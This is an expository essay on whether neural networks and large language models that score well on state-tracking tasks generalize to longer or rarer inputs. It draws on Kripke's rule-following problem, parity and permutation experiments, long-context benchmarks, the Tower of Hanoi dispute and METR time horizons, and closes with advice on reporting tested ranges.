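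The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the facts that Kripke considers and rejects as answers to the sceptic. They include the person's disposition to give sums, the workings of a machine that embodies addition, and the simplicity of addition compared with quus. The sceptic can answer the appeal to dispositions, for example, by redefining quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for the person to handle.

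Nelson Goodman's "grue" raises a similar problem about prediction. An object is grue if it is green before some time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed before t fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two lead to different predictions about emeralds after t. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox means that induction requires distinguishing predicates that can be projected to new cases from those that cannot. Goodman favoured predicates that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green", but a network with random starting weights has no such history to draw on.

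The counterpart for automata is a machine that tracks parity up to symbol 40 and then reverses its answers. On this view, the transformers' failure on longer inputs is only an example of the general fact that finite data are consistent with more than one rule.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models and concludes that no finite set of correct answers, including answers to unfamiliar inputs, shows by itself that a model has acquired a rule. It also reports that models trained on addition are near-perfect on numbers of familiar length but collapse on longer ones, "as the plus/quus problem predicts".

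The first conclusion is sound. But the quus argument shows only that past answers fit several continuations, not which one a learner will follow, so it does not predict a collapse. The LSTM's training data were just as finite as the transformers', and the LSTM continued correctly.

Barman and colleagues also suggest that a system that follows a rule should at worst lose accuracy gradually, as it runs into limits of memory or numerical precision. The drifting dial is a counterexample, because it updates its state once per symbol and still fails abruptly. A sudden collapse is therefore not a reliable sign that a network lacks the step-by-step rule.

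#### What fills the gap between data and function

If the data do not determine the function, something about the learner must. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) shows how added assumptions can do this. Suppose a function turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2]. Assume that deleting all items of some value has the same effect before or after applying the function, and that the same is true of replacing each value with another. These assumptions determine the output for [2, 4, 3]. Deleting the 3 leaves [2, 4], which must become [4, 2], so 4 comes before 2 in the output. Deleting the 2 leaves [4, 3], which must become [3, 4], so 3 comes before 4. The output is therefore [3, 4, 2]. With these two assumptions, one example of length two determines the function on lists of every length.

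Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could doubt the assumptions too. But researchers can study which assumptions a trained network's architecture and training amount to in practice. The best evidence comes from the 125 languages that Yang and colleagues tested. All the networks they kept fitted the available answers, but whether the best ones remained accurate on longer strings depended largely on whether the language was in C-RASP. An arbitrary choice among the functions that fit those answers would not have followed this pattern.

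Zhang and Li's results support the same conclusion, though less directly, because their transformers did not fit the training data. On nine tasks, they grouped states for which a transformer gave similar output probabilities, without specifying the groups in advance, and the groups matched the algebraic classes exactly. The same pattern appeared in Mamba-2, a non-transformer design that carries a hidden state from symbol to symbol. On each of three tasks, two of three small Mamba-2 networks learned the class but not its members.

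Such regularities have limits. When networks were trained on addition, the starting weights and the order of the data could determine whether a network generalized to longer numbers. Extending any of these findings to a new architecture also relies on induction, but so does every other empirical science, so this is no special reason to doubt findings about networks.

Kripke's sceptic allows us to know everything about a person's mind and behaviour and asks which of these facts makes it true that the person meant "plus", so his problem is not mainly about prediction. The every-length claim does not depend on an answer, because it concerns only outputs up to a stated bound, which the network's weights and arithmetic determine.

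Calling an output a mistake raises the sceptic's question again. The network whose table of remainders stops at 75 makes no errors if its own table defines the task, and we can redescribe any failure in this way. The output is wrong because it disagrees with the transition table that the researchers chose before training. As Barman and colleagues explain, Kripke's solution also looks outside the individual, to a community that corrects its members' answers. They object that a language model is checked only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgements about particular cases. This objection is weaker for automata, because testers can use the transition table to mark any sequence they invent.

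### Whether longer inputs belong to the task

A more practical objection is that nobody trained these networks on longer sequences, so they can't have generalized wrongly. D'Amour and colleagues describe a test on new data from the training distribution as a contract about average performance on such data. A transformer that is accurate at length 40 satisfies this contract regardless of its accuracy at length 128. If it is only used to check 40-bit blocks, its errors at length 128 do not matter.

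The objection holds for the claim about training lengths, since errors on longer inputs don't contradict it. But if someone uses the score at length 40 to support the claim that the network tracks parity up to length 128, errors on 128-symbol sequences refute that claim. Whether the network has misgeneralized therefore depends on which claim the score was supposed to support.

Some of the failures don't involve longer inputs. The parity transformers also lost accuracy on 40-symbol sequences with very many or very few 1s. In training, 0 and 1 were equally likely, so every 40-symbol sequence had the same probability, 1 in 2⁴⁰. But sequences with 38 1s were much rarer as a group than sequences with 20, because there are only 780 of them, compared with about 138 billion with 20.

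Sequences with 38 1s were therefore part of the task, but errors on all 780 of them would lower average accuracy by less than one part in a billion. Those errors would break a guarantee of correctness on every sequence of 40 symbols, but not the guarantee about average performance.

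## Tests of large language models

Researchers who train a small transformer on parity know which sequences were in its training data. Most developers of large language models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot tell how often it includes a list of 40 swaps or a question about the result, and they can only estimate which lengths were common in training. The strict form of the training-length claim requires test inputs drawn from the training distribution, which only the developer can provide. Outsiders can still measure how accuracy changes as inputs grow.

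The result also depends on what a model may do before it answers. If it must answer directly, the test measures what its layers compute in a single pass. If it can write out intermediate states, it can take one step per symbol, and the test measures how reliably it repeats a small operation. If it can run code, a short program can track the state, and the test measures whether the model can express the rule as a program.

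### Four kinds of variable assignment

The newest results come from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, which tests models on lists of variable assignments in a benchmark called StateBench. Its four levels follow the algebraic classes behind the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, and each corresponds to a kind of program statement. The last column below is an invented example, starting from x = 4, y = 2 and t = 0.

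| Level | In a program | The same three steps at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | `let x = 4` | t ← 0, x ← 4, y ← 2 |
| Reassignment | `var x = 4`, later `x = 2` | t ← 4, x ← 2, y ← 4 |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` | t ← t + 4, x ← x + 8, y ← y + 2 (modulo 10) |
| Swapping variables | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | t ← x, x ← y, y ← t |

The researchers first generate a list at the hardest level, which mixes swaps with assignments of new constants. For the self-reference level, they replace each copying step with an increment that has the same effect. For the reassignment level, they replace each copying step with the value it would have copied. For the constants level, they make every assignment repeat the variable's initial value. The four versions have the same number of variables and assignments, so differences in accuracy between levels must come from the kind of assignment.

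A model can solve the two easier levels by looking up a value. In a list of constants, any assignment to x gives the answer, and in a list of reassignments, the last assignment to x gives it. With self-reference, the model has to add up all the increments since x last received a constant, and with swaps it has to follow a value from one variable to another. The researchers compared the levels by sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output. The median is 0.08 for the two easier levels and about 0.75 for the two harder ones. Many of the short Python functions in CruxEval, a test of code understanding, have very low sensitivity, and many others have very high sensitivity.

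StateBench lists contain 8 to 64,000 assignments and come in six wordings, including program code, instructions for filling in a spreadsheet, and a story about people moving between rooms.

#### Open models with known training lengths

The training lengths of some open models are public. The researchers tested two seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one a transformer and the other a hybrid that also contains Gated DeltaNet layers, along with smaller models trained on the same text. Most of the training used sequences of up to 8,000 tokens, and a final stage used up to 64,000. The test inputs were up to 128,000 tokens long. The models chose from five candidate final states, so random guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. The researchers do not mention letting the models write out their reasoning or run code in this part of the study.

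All the models did well on constants except a transformer with 275 million parameters, which fell to chance beyond 8,000 tokens. On reassignment, the two larger models reached only about 90 percent, and every model lost some accuracy even within the first 8,000 tokens. With swaps, all the models were at chance at every length, including the shortest.

These figures are generous because they are each model's best result from the six wordings. Some small models were almost perfect when the constants were hidden in an essay as "special magic numbers", a wording borrowed from the popular RULER test, but close to chance when the same lists were written as spreadsheet instructions. The automaton and the number of assignments were identical. A model trained on 8,000-token documents may therefore have seen few that resemble an 8,000-token list of assignments.

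#### Frontier models

The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to produce the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on constants and reassignment. On self-reference and swaps, accuracy fell as the lists grew and reached chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Accuracy on the hardest problems was near zero, which is roughly chance when there are no options to choose from.

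StateBench's shortest and longest prompts contain very roughly 7 to 15 tokens per assignment, so 10,000 tokens hold about 700 to 1,400 assignments. That is more than the 100 symbols in most automaton experiments, but a small part of the input that large language models accept.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* does not state how many reasoning tokens these four models could use or whether they could run code. Running code seems unlikely, because a program of a few lines would solve all four levels at any length. The number of reasoning tokens matters more for interpreting the results. A model that writes 10 tokens per update needs 10,000 tokens for a list of 1,000 assignments and 640,000 for a list of 64,000. A wrong answer on a long list would be a failure to carry out the step-by-step rule only if the model made a mistake in one of the updates.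 The model could also have run out of tokens or never tried to write out the updates.

The results count against the claim that these models can handle lists of every length up to 64,000 assignments, at least under the conditions of the test. They are much weaker evidence about what the models compute on short lists, where accuracy was higher.

### Cups, coins and orders at half a million tokens

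The test conditions are clearer in *LEAPS*, whose fairground game is one of six state-tracking tasks. The researchers tested five commercial models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 problems per task at the greatest length, 512,000 tokens. The models could reason in writing, at a medium setting if they had one. The researchers told the models not to rely on code because they wanted to know how well the models track states on their own.

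The cup game has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and the model answers a question about one table. A random guess places a ball correctly one time in five. In a second task, the model tracks the number of coins in each pile as coins are added and removed and piles change places. In a third, it works out how many shares a new order would trade, and at what price, after a long series of orders to buy, sell and cancel. On all three tasks, the models often did about as well as a simple guessing strategy or worse, although they had almost no trouble finding a stated fact in texts of the same length.

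A rough calculation suggests that lack of space for written steps was not the main obstacle in the cup game. If one swap takes about 15 tokens, the input contains about 34,000 swaps, but only about 340 of them concern the table in question. Writing those out at 20 tokens each would take 6,800 tokens. That would have fitted easily within the limit of 16,384 extra reasoning tokens in the tests of open models, which also used shorter inputs. But a model must first pick out the relevant swaps. One version of Qwen 3.5 instead worked through every table's swaps in turn and reached the token limit before answering.

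*LEAPS* varied the reasoning-token allowance for open models on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Raising it from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it further to 32,000 did not. Models trained to reason in writing often scored lower than the base models they came from, which answered directly. Writing out steps makes it possible for a model to follow the intended algorithm but does not ensure that it will. Similarly, a scratchpad alone did not help the small transformers on parity.

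#### More swaps, and the list in reverse

In the standard coin task, 10 percent of the operations swap two piles and the rest add or remove a coin. Raising the share of swaps to 90 percent lowered scores by as much as half on shorter inputs. Additions and removals to one pile can be summed in any order, but the order of swaps matters, so the drop agrees with the gap between StateBench's levels. At 128,000 tokens, scores were about 60 percent with either share of swaps. A model that was off by 40 coins per pile would get the same score, and one that repeated the initial number of coins would score higher.

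The other variation listed the market orders with the latest first. A program that reads the list from top to bottom and updates its state after each order would give wrong answers. Yet most scores changed by less than three percentage points, even for Kimi Linear, a model with recurrent layers. Yen and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not necessarily process such tasks sequentially. The evidence is weak for models that already scored near chance, because a model that does not track the state at all would do equally badly in either direction.

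Accuracy on one of these tasks also poorly predicts accuracy on another. In a comparison of 23 models at 96,000 tokens, accuracy on the cup game correlated little with accuracy on any other task, although most of the remaining state-tracking tasks correlated moderately with one another.

### One update and a hundred updates

A model that fails on a long list may be unable to perform a single update, or it may be able to perform one but not many in a row. *WMIP* (2026), a test of cumulative state tracking modelled on working-memory experiments, compares these two abilities directly. Across all the models tested, accuracy was 84.9 percent on single-step arithmetic problems and 31.7 percent on problems that required keeping a running total through several updates.

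Accuracy also fell as the total number of updates grew, from 44.4 percent with 3 updates to 0.8 percent with 100. The updates were spread over several quantities. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 2 of 20 problems right. At 100 updates, most answers were in the required format but wrong, so formatting errors explain only a small part of the decline.

A further breakdown counts only the updates to the quantity in the question.

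| Updates to the quantity in question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (percent) | 52.4 | 32.2 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

When only one update is relevant, the arithmetic is a single step, yet accuracy is more than 30 points lower than on single-step problems. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from finding the relevant update among the others, or from other differences between the two kinds of problem, rather than from accumulated errors. The drifting dial has a different weakness, since it performs every update but gets each one slightly wrong.

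The figures pool models of very different ability, many of them from the smaller open families Granite, Llama and Falcon, and larger models generally did better. The figures also do not isolate the effect of written steps. A limit on response length cut off all 140 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers in the test of different numbers of updates, so its scores there reflect the limit and not its ability to track a total. Each number of updates had its own newly generated problems, so the decline was measured across different sets of problems, not by making the same problems longer.

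### The largest size without an error

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes a stricter measure than average accuracy, the zero-error horizon. Let Tₙ be the set of all problems of size up to n, and C the set of problems that the model answers correctly. The horizon is then

max {n : Tₙ ⊆ C},

the largest size up to which the model gets every single problem right. Measuring it requires testing every problem at each size until an error occurs.

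For parity, the size is the length of the string. The December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 was right on all 30 strings of one to four symbols, but it answered 1 instead of 0 for 11000, which contains two 1s. Its horizon for parity was therefore 4. Its horizon for multiplication was 126, since it got every product of numbers up to 126 right but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

Sato tested the model without tools. The multiplication prompt told it to "Answer with only the integer", so the answer could not include intermediate steps. A calculator could extend the horizon for multiplication indefinitely, as Sato points out, though a model may still fail to call it or misuse the result. Written reasoning did not remove every error of this kind. In January 2026, the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often judged an unbalanced string of brackets to be balanced. Sato found this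 example after trying many patterns in the public web interface, where answers vary, so it shows that such errors occur but does not establish an error rate.

A horizon of 4 on parity means that the model got at least one of the 32 strings of length five wrong, but it could have got the other 31 right. A single transformer layer can count to five and look up whether the count is odd or even, so the result doesn't show a limit of the transformer design. Language models also read text in tokens that can span several digits, so the model may not receive 11000 as five separate symbols.

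The error shows that the model is not guaranteed to be correct on every short string under that prompt. Sato regards such strings as natural inputs from within the training distribution. This is plausible for strings of five digits, which any large collection of text must contain, but less obvious for questions about their parity, and only OpenAI could check.

#### Sensitivity to the prompt

Because a single mistake ends the horizon, small changes can move it a long way. Sato measured multiplication in several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family. The versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6 percent of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their first errors came at different points, giving horizons of 33 and 42. With a prompt that told the model to act as a calculator, the horizons were 46 and 40, which reversed the order. The horizon depends on both the model and the prompt,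 so a claim about the model alone requires tests with several prompts.

Sato also looked for memorization by comparing accuracy on problems with their frequency in C4, a public collection of web text. The correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.27 in the smallest model but only 0.04 in the largest, which Sato interprets as a shift from memorization to calculation. However, C4 can only approximate Qwen2.5's training data, and the correlation might weaken partly because the larger models make few errors of any kind.

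Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 since Sato's measurements. StateBench tests one successor, GPT-6 Sol, but it uses lists of assignments and does not measure a zero-error horizon, so its results do not confirm or update the horizon of 4 that Sato reported for parity.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known argument about long execution arose from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of n discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

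Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to models that reason in writing, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. The models had to list the moves themselves, and a program checked each one. Claude solved the puzzle almost every time with five discs, but its accuracy collapsed to near zero with eight. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

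A steady error rate cannot explain such a sharp drop. If a model solved the 31-move, five-disc puzzle 95 percent of the time and was equally reliable on every move, it would complete the 255 moves of the eight-disc puzzle with probability 0.95^(255/31), or about 66 percent. Either moves become harder to get right as the number of discs grows, or something other than isolated errors stops the model. The position of Claude's first error also suggests that the error rate is not steady. It came after more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, but before move 50 with twelve.

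The Tower of Hanoi tests more than length generalization, because each extra disc enlarges the automaton as well as lengthening the sequence of moves. With n discs there are 3ⁿ permitted arrangements, 243 for five discs and 6,561 for eight. In a parity test, the automaton stays the same however long the input is.

#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the collapse reflected the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens per move, a complete list of moves for 13 discs needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token limit. But a list for 12 discs needs only 41,000 and one for eight only 2,550, so the limit cannot explain failures at eight discs. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models cut their output short before reaching the limit. Lawsen cites one output in which a model wrote that the pattern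 continues and that it would stop to avoid excessive length.

A second objection is that Shojaee and colleagues included unsolvable puzzles and scored every answer to them as a failure. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, subject to rules about who may be left with whom. When the boat holds three people, no solution exists for six or more pairs, so the results for those sizes provide no evidence about the models. The objection does not apply to the failures at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists and Claude typically made an invalid move within its first four.

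Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the arrangement that the previous moves had produced. This kept each reply short, which removed the need to abbreviate. The model still had difficulty at around eight discs, in ten trials for each size. When two copies of the model took turns, difficulties began at four discs, often because the copies moved discs back and forth without making progress.

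Short requests also change what the test measures. The prompt supplies the current arrangement of the discs, so the model no longer has to track it over hundreds of moves, but it does have to work out which move of the overall solution comes next. This suggests that the remaining failures come at least partly from trouble planning the next moves, not only from trouble keeping track of the discs.

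On River Crossing puzzles that were all solvable, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled up to 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which can take 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution. A model can thus find a long solution easily when the moves follow a simple pattern.

#### Writing the rule and carrying it out

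Two experiments from the dispute test whether models can apply a rule they have been given. Shojaee and colleagues put a complete recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to execute it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of discs as without it. They found the same for a puzzle with checkers, but the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle searches through possible moves and backtracks from dead ends. Carrying out such a search by hand can take far more steps than the solution has moves, so the Tower of Hanoi is the better test of whether models can execute a known solution.

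Lawsen instead asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models for a Lua program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. The models usually wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, but they did not run it or list the solution's 32,767 moves. Lawsen describes the trials as too few for firm statistics.

These results are compatible. The models could state a rule that works for any number of discs but could not apply it reliably for a few hundred moves. The Lua result supports the every-length claim for a system that runs the program, but the computer carries out the updates, so the result does not support the procedure claim about the network. It is also only modest evidence that the network understands the rule, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the training text probably contains many copies of the solution.

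The content of the training text may also explain some of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude did badly on River Crossing because examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web. They did not have access to the training data, so they inferred this rarity partly from the failure it was meant to explain. Testing their explanation would require counting such puzzles directly in the model's training text, as researchers can count the 1s in a parity network's training data.

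## How far the lesson carries from small automata to large models

The argument from small automata to large language models has four premises.

- Small networks with near-perfect scores often compute their answers in ways that fail on longer or rarer inputs.
- Large models have much the same design and learn by the same method, which favours such computations.
- Tests of large models consist mostly of short, common inputs.
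- People use the models on inputs beyond those in the tests.

If all four hold, a high score alone does not support the claim that a large model will be reliable outside the tested range, though the model will not necessarily fail there.

### Tasks that do extend to longer inputs

Small networks don't always fail on longer inputs. The transformers that Yang and colleagues trained on languages in C-RASP stayed almost perfect well beyond the training length, and recurrent networks can do better still. Ebrahimi and colleagues found an extreme case when they built training sets from the shortest sequences upwards, using every sequence of one length before moving on to the next. An LSTM that received the correct state after every symbol needed only eight sequences, none of which can have had more than three symbols, to learn parity at all lengths up to 30.

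A transformer trained the same way needed about a million sequences to learn parity up to length 20. That is close to the total of 1,048,572 possible sequences with 2 to 19 symbols, so the transformer learned little about longer sequences from shorter ones.

The successes show that the first premise is true only for some combinations of task, network and training data. A tester who wants to rely on them in a particular case needs a reason to think that the combination is favourable. For small transformers, the task's membership in C-RASP is such a reason, though an imperfect one. No comparable criterion exists yet for requests such as repairing a program or summarising a contract.

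### Size, design and training data

Li and colleagues provide the closest link between small networks and language models. They found that Pythia-160M learned a shortcut that failed on longer sequences, even though it had already been trained on ordinary text. But the model is tiny by current standards, and larger networks might learn computations that keep working at greater lengths.

Size alone does not seem to make transformers generalize to longer inputs. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares larger fixed-depth transformers with networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the input. On state tracking, repetition substantially improved accuracy on longer sequences if the operations and positions had a suitable representation. Enlarging the repeated part extended the range further, but enlarging the fixed-depth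 transformers brought no comparable gain. Even with repetition, accuracy fell toward chance on much longer sequences.

In the same experiments, running moderately more repetitions at test time, in proportion to input length, improved accuracy on longer sequences. This result is more consistent with a network that gradually refines its answer than with one that performs exactly one operation per repetition. A network with enough sequential steps for the intended algorithm may therefore use them for a different procedure.

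Some large models also contain recurrent layers, so results from small transformers are weaker evidence about them. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, small hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, trained directly on the task, stayed nearly perfect on constants, reassignment and self-reference at up to 64,000 assignments. But the hybrid version of Olmo 3, trained on general text, performed at chance on swaps. A model whose design makes an update easy to learn may still not learn it from general training.

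#### Training on every length

Developers could instead train on all the lengths that users will need. Ebrahimi and colleagues agree that this would work in principle, but they think it is hard to say how much data would be enough. In their own measurements, the amount can grow quickly. The table gives the number of sequences a transformer needed when it received the correct state after every symbol.

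| Task | Length 20 only | All lengths from 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (two states) | 644 | 2,000 |
| Addition modulo 5 (five states) | 9,200 | 2 million |

Increasing the number of states from two to five multiplied the data needed for the mixture of lengths by a thousand, and longer sequences need even more.

Writing out the running sums reduced the number of training sequences needed for addition modulo 5, at all lengths up to 20, from 2 million to 1,700. The networks had six layers and started from random weights, so a large pretrained model might need far fewer examples. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how these data requirements carry over to realistic tasks such as executing code.

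### Written steps and running code

A model that writes out its reasoning can take one step per symbol, so its number of layers no longer limits how many steps it can take. Writing also helps against drift, because the model writes each state as a definite word or number, and small numerical errors do not pass to the next step. But the model can still write the wrong state, and the next step then starts from it.

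*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines how such errors build up in looped transformers, which repeat the same layers. The networks had to follow chains of links in a knowledge graph, a collection of connected facts. At extreme lengths, the intermediate results became less reliable as repetitions increased, and the networks had little ability to recover from a wrong one. If the risk of an error rises from step to step, the success rate falls faster with length than it would at a constant risk.

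Suppose one system makes an error at each step with probability 0.0005, and another does so at step t with probability t/1,000,000. Both complete 1,000 steps without an error about 61 percent of the time. At 4,000 steps, the system with the constant error rate succeeds 13.5 percent of the time, but the one with the rising error rate succeeds only about once in 3,000 attempts.

The positions of the errors distinguish these systems, although success rates at 1,000 steps do not. The system with the constant risk gets through the first 500 steps 78 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the system with the rising risk. A tester who records where each first error occurs could therefore detect a rising risk without going beyond 1,000 steps. The experiments don't show whether written reasoning has a rising risk, because they concern activations passed from one repetition to the next,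 not words.

Having the model run code is a better reply where it applies, because a computer can execute a correct program for millions of steps without losing the state. The model must still write the program, supply the right data and use the program when it is needed. The approach also requires a state that a program can represent. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) links state-tracking failures to long conversations that lose coherence and to models that switch inconsistently between two meanings of an ambiguous word. A short program that records everything two speakers have agreed on so far would be hard to write.

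### Which inputs are familiar

Tests of large models include relatively few long and difficult tasks. In January, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, enlarged its suite of software tasks to 228, of which 31 take a skilled person eight hours or longer. Tests also differ from ordinary use in more than length. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) observes that most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, while tasks at work often depend on other people and on goals that change along the way.

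Large models, however, may have trained on so much text that most of what people ask is familiar, even if the tests do not cover it. Many requests probably are familiar, which may keep average accuracy high. Suppose that 98 percent of requests resemble the training data and the model gets all of them right, while on the other 2 percent it guesses between two answers. Its overall accuracy is 99 percent, but it is right only half the time for someone whose requests all fall within the 2 percent.

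A task can also be familiar in some respects and unfamiliar in others. A change of wording alone, such as StateBench's switch to spreadsheet instructions, could bring small models close to chance. Even on a task as common as multiplication, the range of numbers tested affects how models compare. Sato found that the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters both got every product of numbers up to 20 right, but on products up to 99 × 99, the smaller model made 668 errors and the larger one 141.

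### Random swaps and ordinary tasks

Tracking random permutations may be harder than the tasks people give to models, because no later input corrects a mistake. If a model misses one swap in S₅, every later state is wrong unless another mistake cancels the first. In the one-bit memory, the next write restores the correct state.

Resets greatly reduce the effect of occasional mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake at each step with probability 0.001. After 1,000 random permutations in S₅, it has made no mistakes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and it is seldom right otherwise. A write resets a one-bit memory, so if one symbol in ten is a write, the final state is wrong only if a mistake has occurred since the last write. The probability of that is about 1 percent. Many practical tasks contain such resets. For instance, a programmer's assistant can reopen a file to see its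 current contents instead of reconstructing them from its earlier edits.

This limits how much the results on permutations reveal about tasks with frequent resets. Some ordinary tasks lack frequent resets, however, including the highly sensitive Python functions in CruxEval. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, even networks that had learned to track swaps at familiar lengths made more errors on the more sensitive lists. Training on the less sensitive lists first had almost no effect on most network designs. The paper leaves open how common such demands are in natural data other than code.

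### A weak and a strong conclusion

Length-generalization failures on small automata support the conclusion that a test score justifies claims only about the range the test covered, unless there is some further reason to extend them. The failures do not establish the stronger conclusion that large models lack real algorithms and merely imitate them on familiar inputs.

Under the weak conclusion, a test score can still be evidence about longer inputs. Suppose that 30 percent of the networks a training method produces are right at all lengths up to some bound, 30 percent are right only at the tested lengths, and 40 percent are wrong at both tested and longer lengths. Passing the test rules out the last group, so the probability that a network is right up to the bound rises from 30 to 50 percent. More tests at the same lengths cannot raise it further, because both remaining groups would pass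 them. Evidence about the training method or the network itself could still raise it.

Nobody knows the proportions of these groups for a large model. Experiments with small networks show that the share that is right only at the tested lengths can be large, and tests of language models on long lists show that the problem also occurs in larger networks. Anyone who extends a score beyond the tested range therefore needs evidence that it holds there. The weak conclusion does not require large models to use the same shortcuts as small ones, because a different mechanism could also fail outside the tested range.

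Concluding that a network has learned no algorithm takes much more evidence than a failure on long inputs. Such a failure does not even show that the network lacks the step-by-step rule, since a network can apply the rule at every step and still fail as small errors accumulate. A shortcut that is exact up to a maximum length is also an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though not the intended one. The large models that could write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi had some representation of a general rule, even if they could not execute it reliably.

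Sato's analysis of multiplication provides some direct evidence against the strong conclusion. One version of Qwen2.5 gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986, the kind of slip a person might make when carrying a digit. Of the smallest model's wrong answers, 58 percent differed from the correct product by a multiple of 10 no greater than 100, compared with 90 percent of the largest model's. Larger models also had relatively more trouble with products that involve carrying, as one would expect if they were calculating.

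This evidence suggests that the larger models depend less on having seen each product before, but it does not establish that they do long multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a memorized table of 100 entries, combined with a good estimate of the product's size, could produce similar errors.

### Declaring a tested range

METR's time-horizon estimates illustrate how to state the limits of a measurement. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite then in use.

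An analysis that METR (2026) published in March helps to explain the limit. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. For a task of length t, METR models the probability of success as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β determines how steeply success falls with length. The same curve has to fit the short tasks and the long ones. An occasional failure on a very easy task flattens it, which can push the estimated horizon up.

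Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours. Replacing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes lowered the estimate to 9 hours, even though the change only improved its results. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task.

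A time horizon also depends on the required success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon was only a little over an hour. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks.

Horizons also depend on the kind of task. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software tasks, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes of visual computer use.

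METR has since published new results, on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The 16-hour notice therefore applies to the suite in use in May, and measuring a wider range requires new tests.

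Time horizons measure difficulty rather than the number of state updates, so they are not themselves evidence about length generalization. For example, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks because a person or model can solve each independently. But the practice of stating where a measurement stops being reliable also applies to state tracking.

### Reporting tests of state tracking

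A report on state tracking should state the range over which its claim holds. For example, others can check the claim that "without tools and with this prompt, the model tracks up to 1,000 random swaps of five objects with an error rate below 0.3 percent." The claim should include the prompt because results can vary with it. Sato measured the zero-error horizon of one Qwen2.5 model on multiplication with five prompts and obtained 26, 41, 41, 31 and 43. For safety-critical uses, Sato recommends taking the lowest value. But measuring a zero-error horizon soon becomes impractical, since parity up to length 30 already requires testing about 2.1 billion strings.

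Accuracy should be reported separately for each length. If a test contains 9,900 short parity sequences and 100 long ones, a network that gets all the short ones right and guesses on the long ones will score about 99.5 percent overall. Rare cases should also be reported separately, with enough deliberately constructed examples to give a meaningful result. For example, by the 3/n rule, it takes 1,000 error-free tests on parity sequences with unusually many 1s to bound the error rate on such sequences at 0.3 percent, no matter how many ordinary sequences the network has classified correctly.

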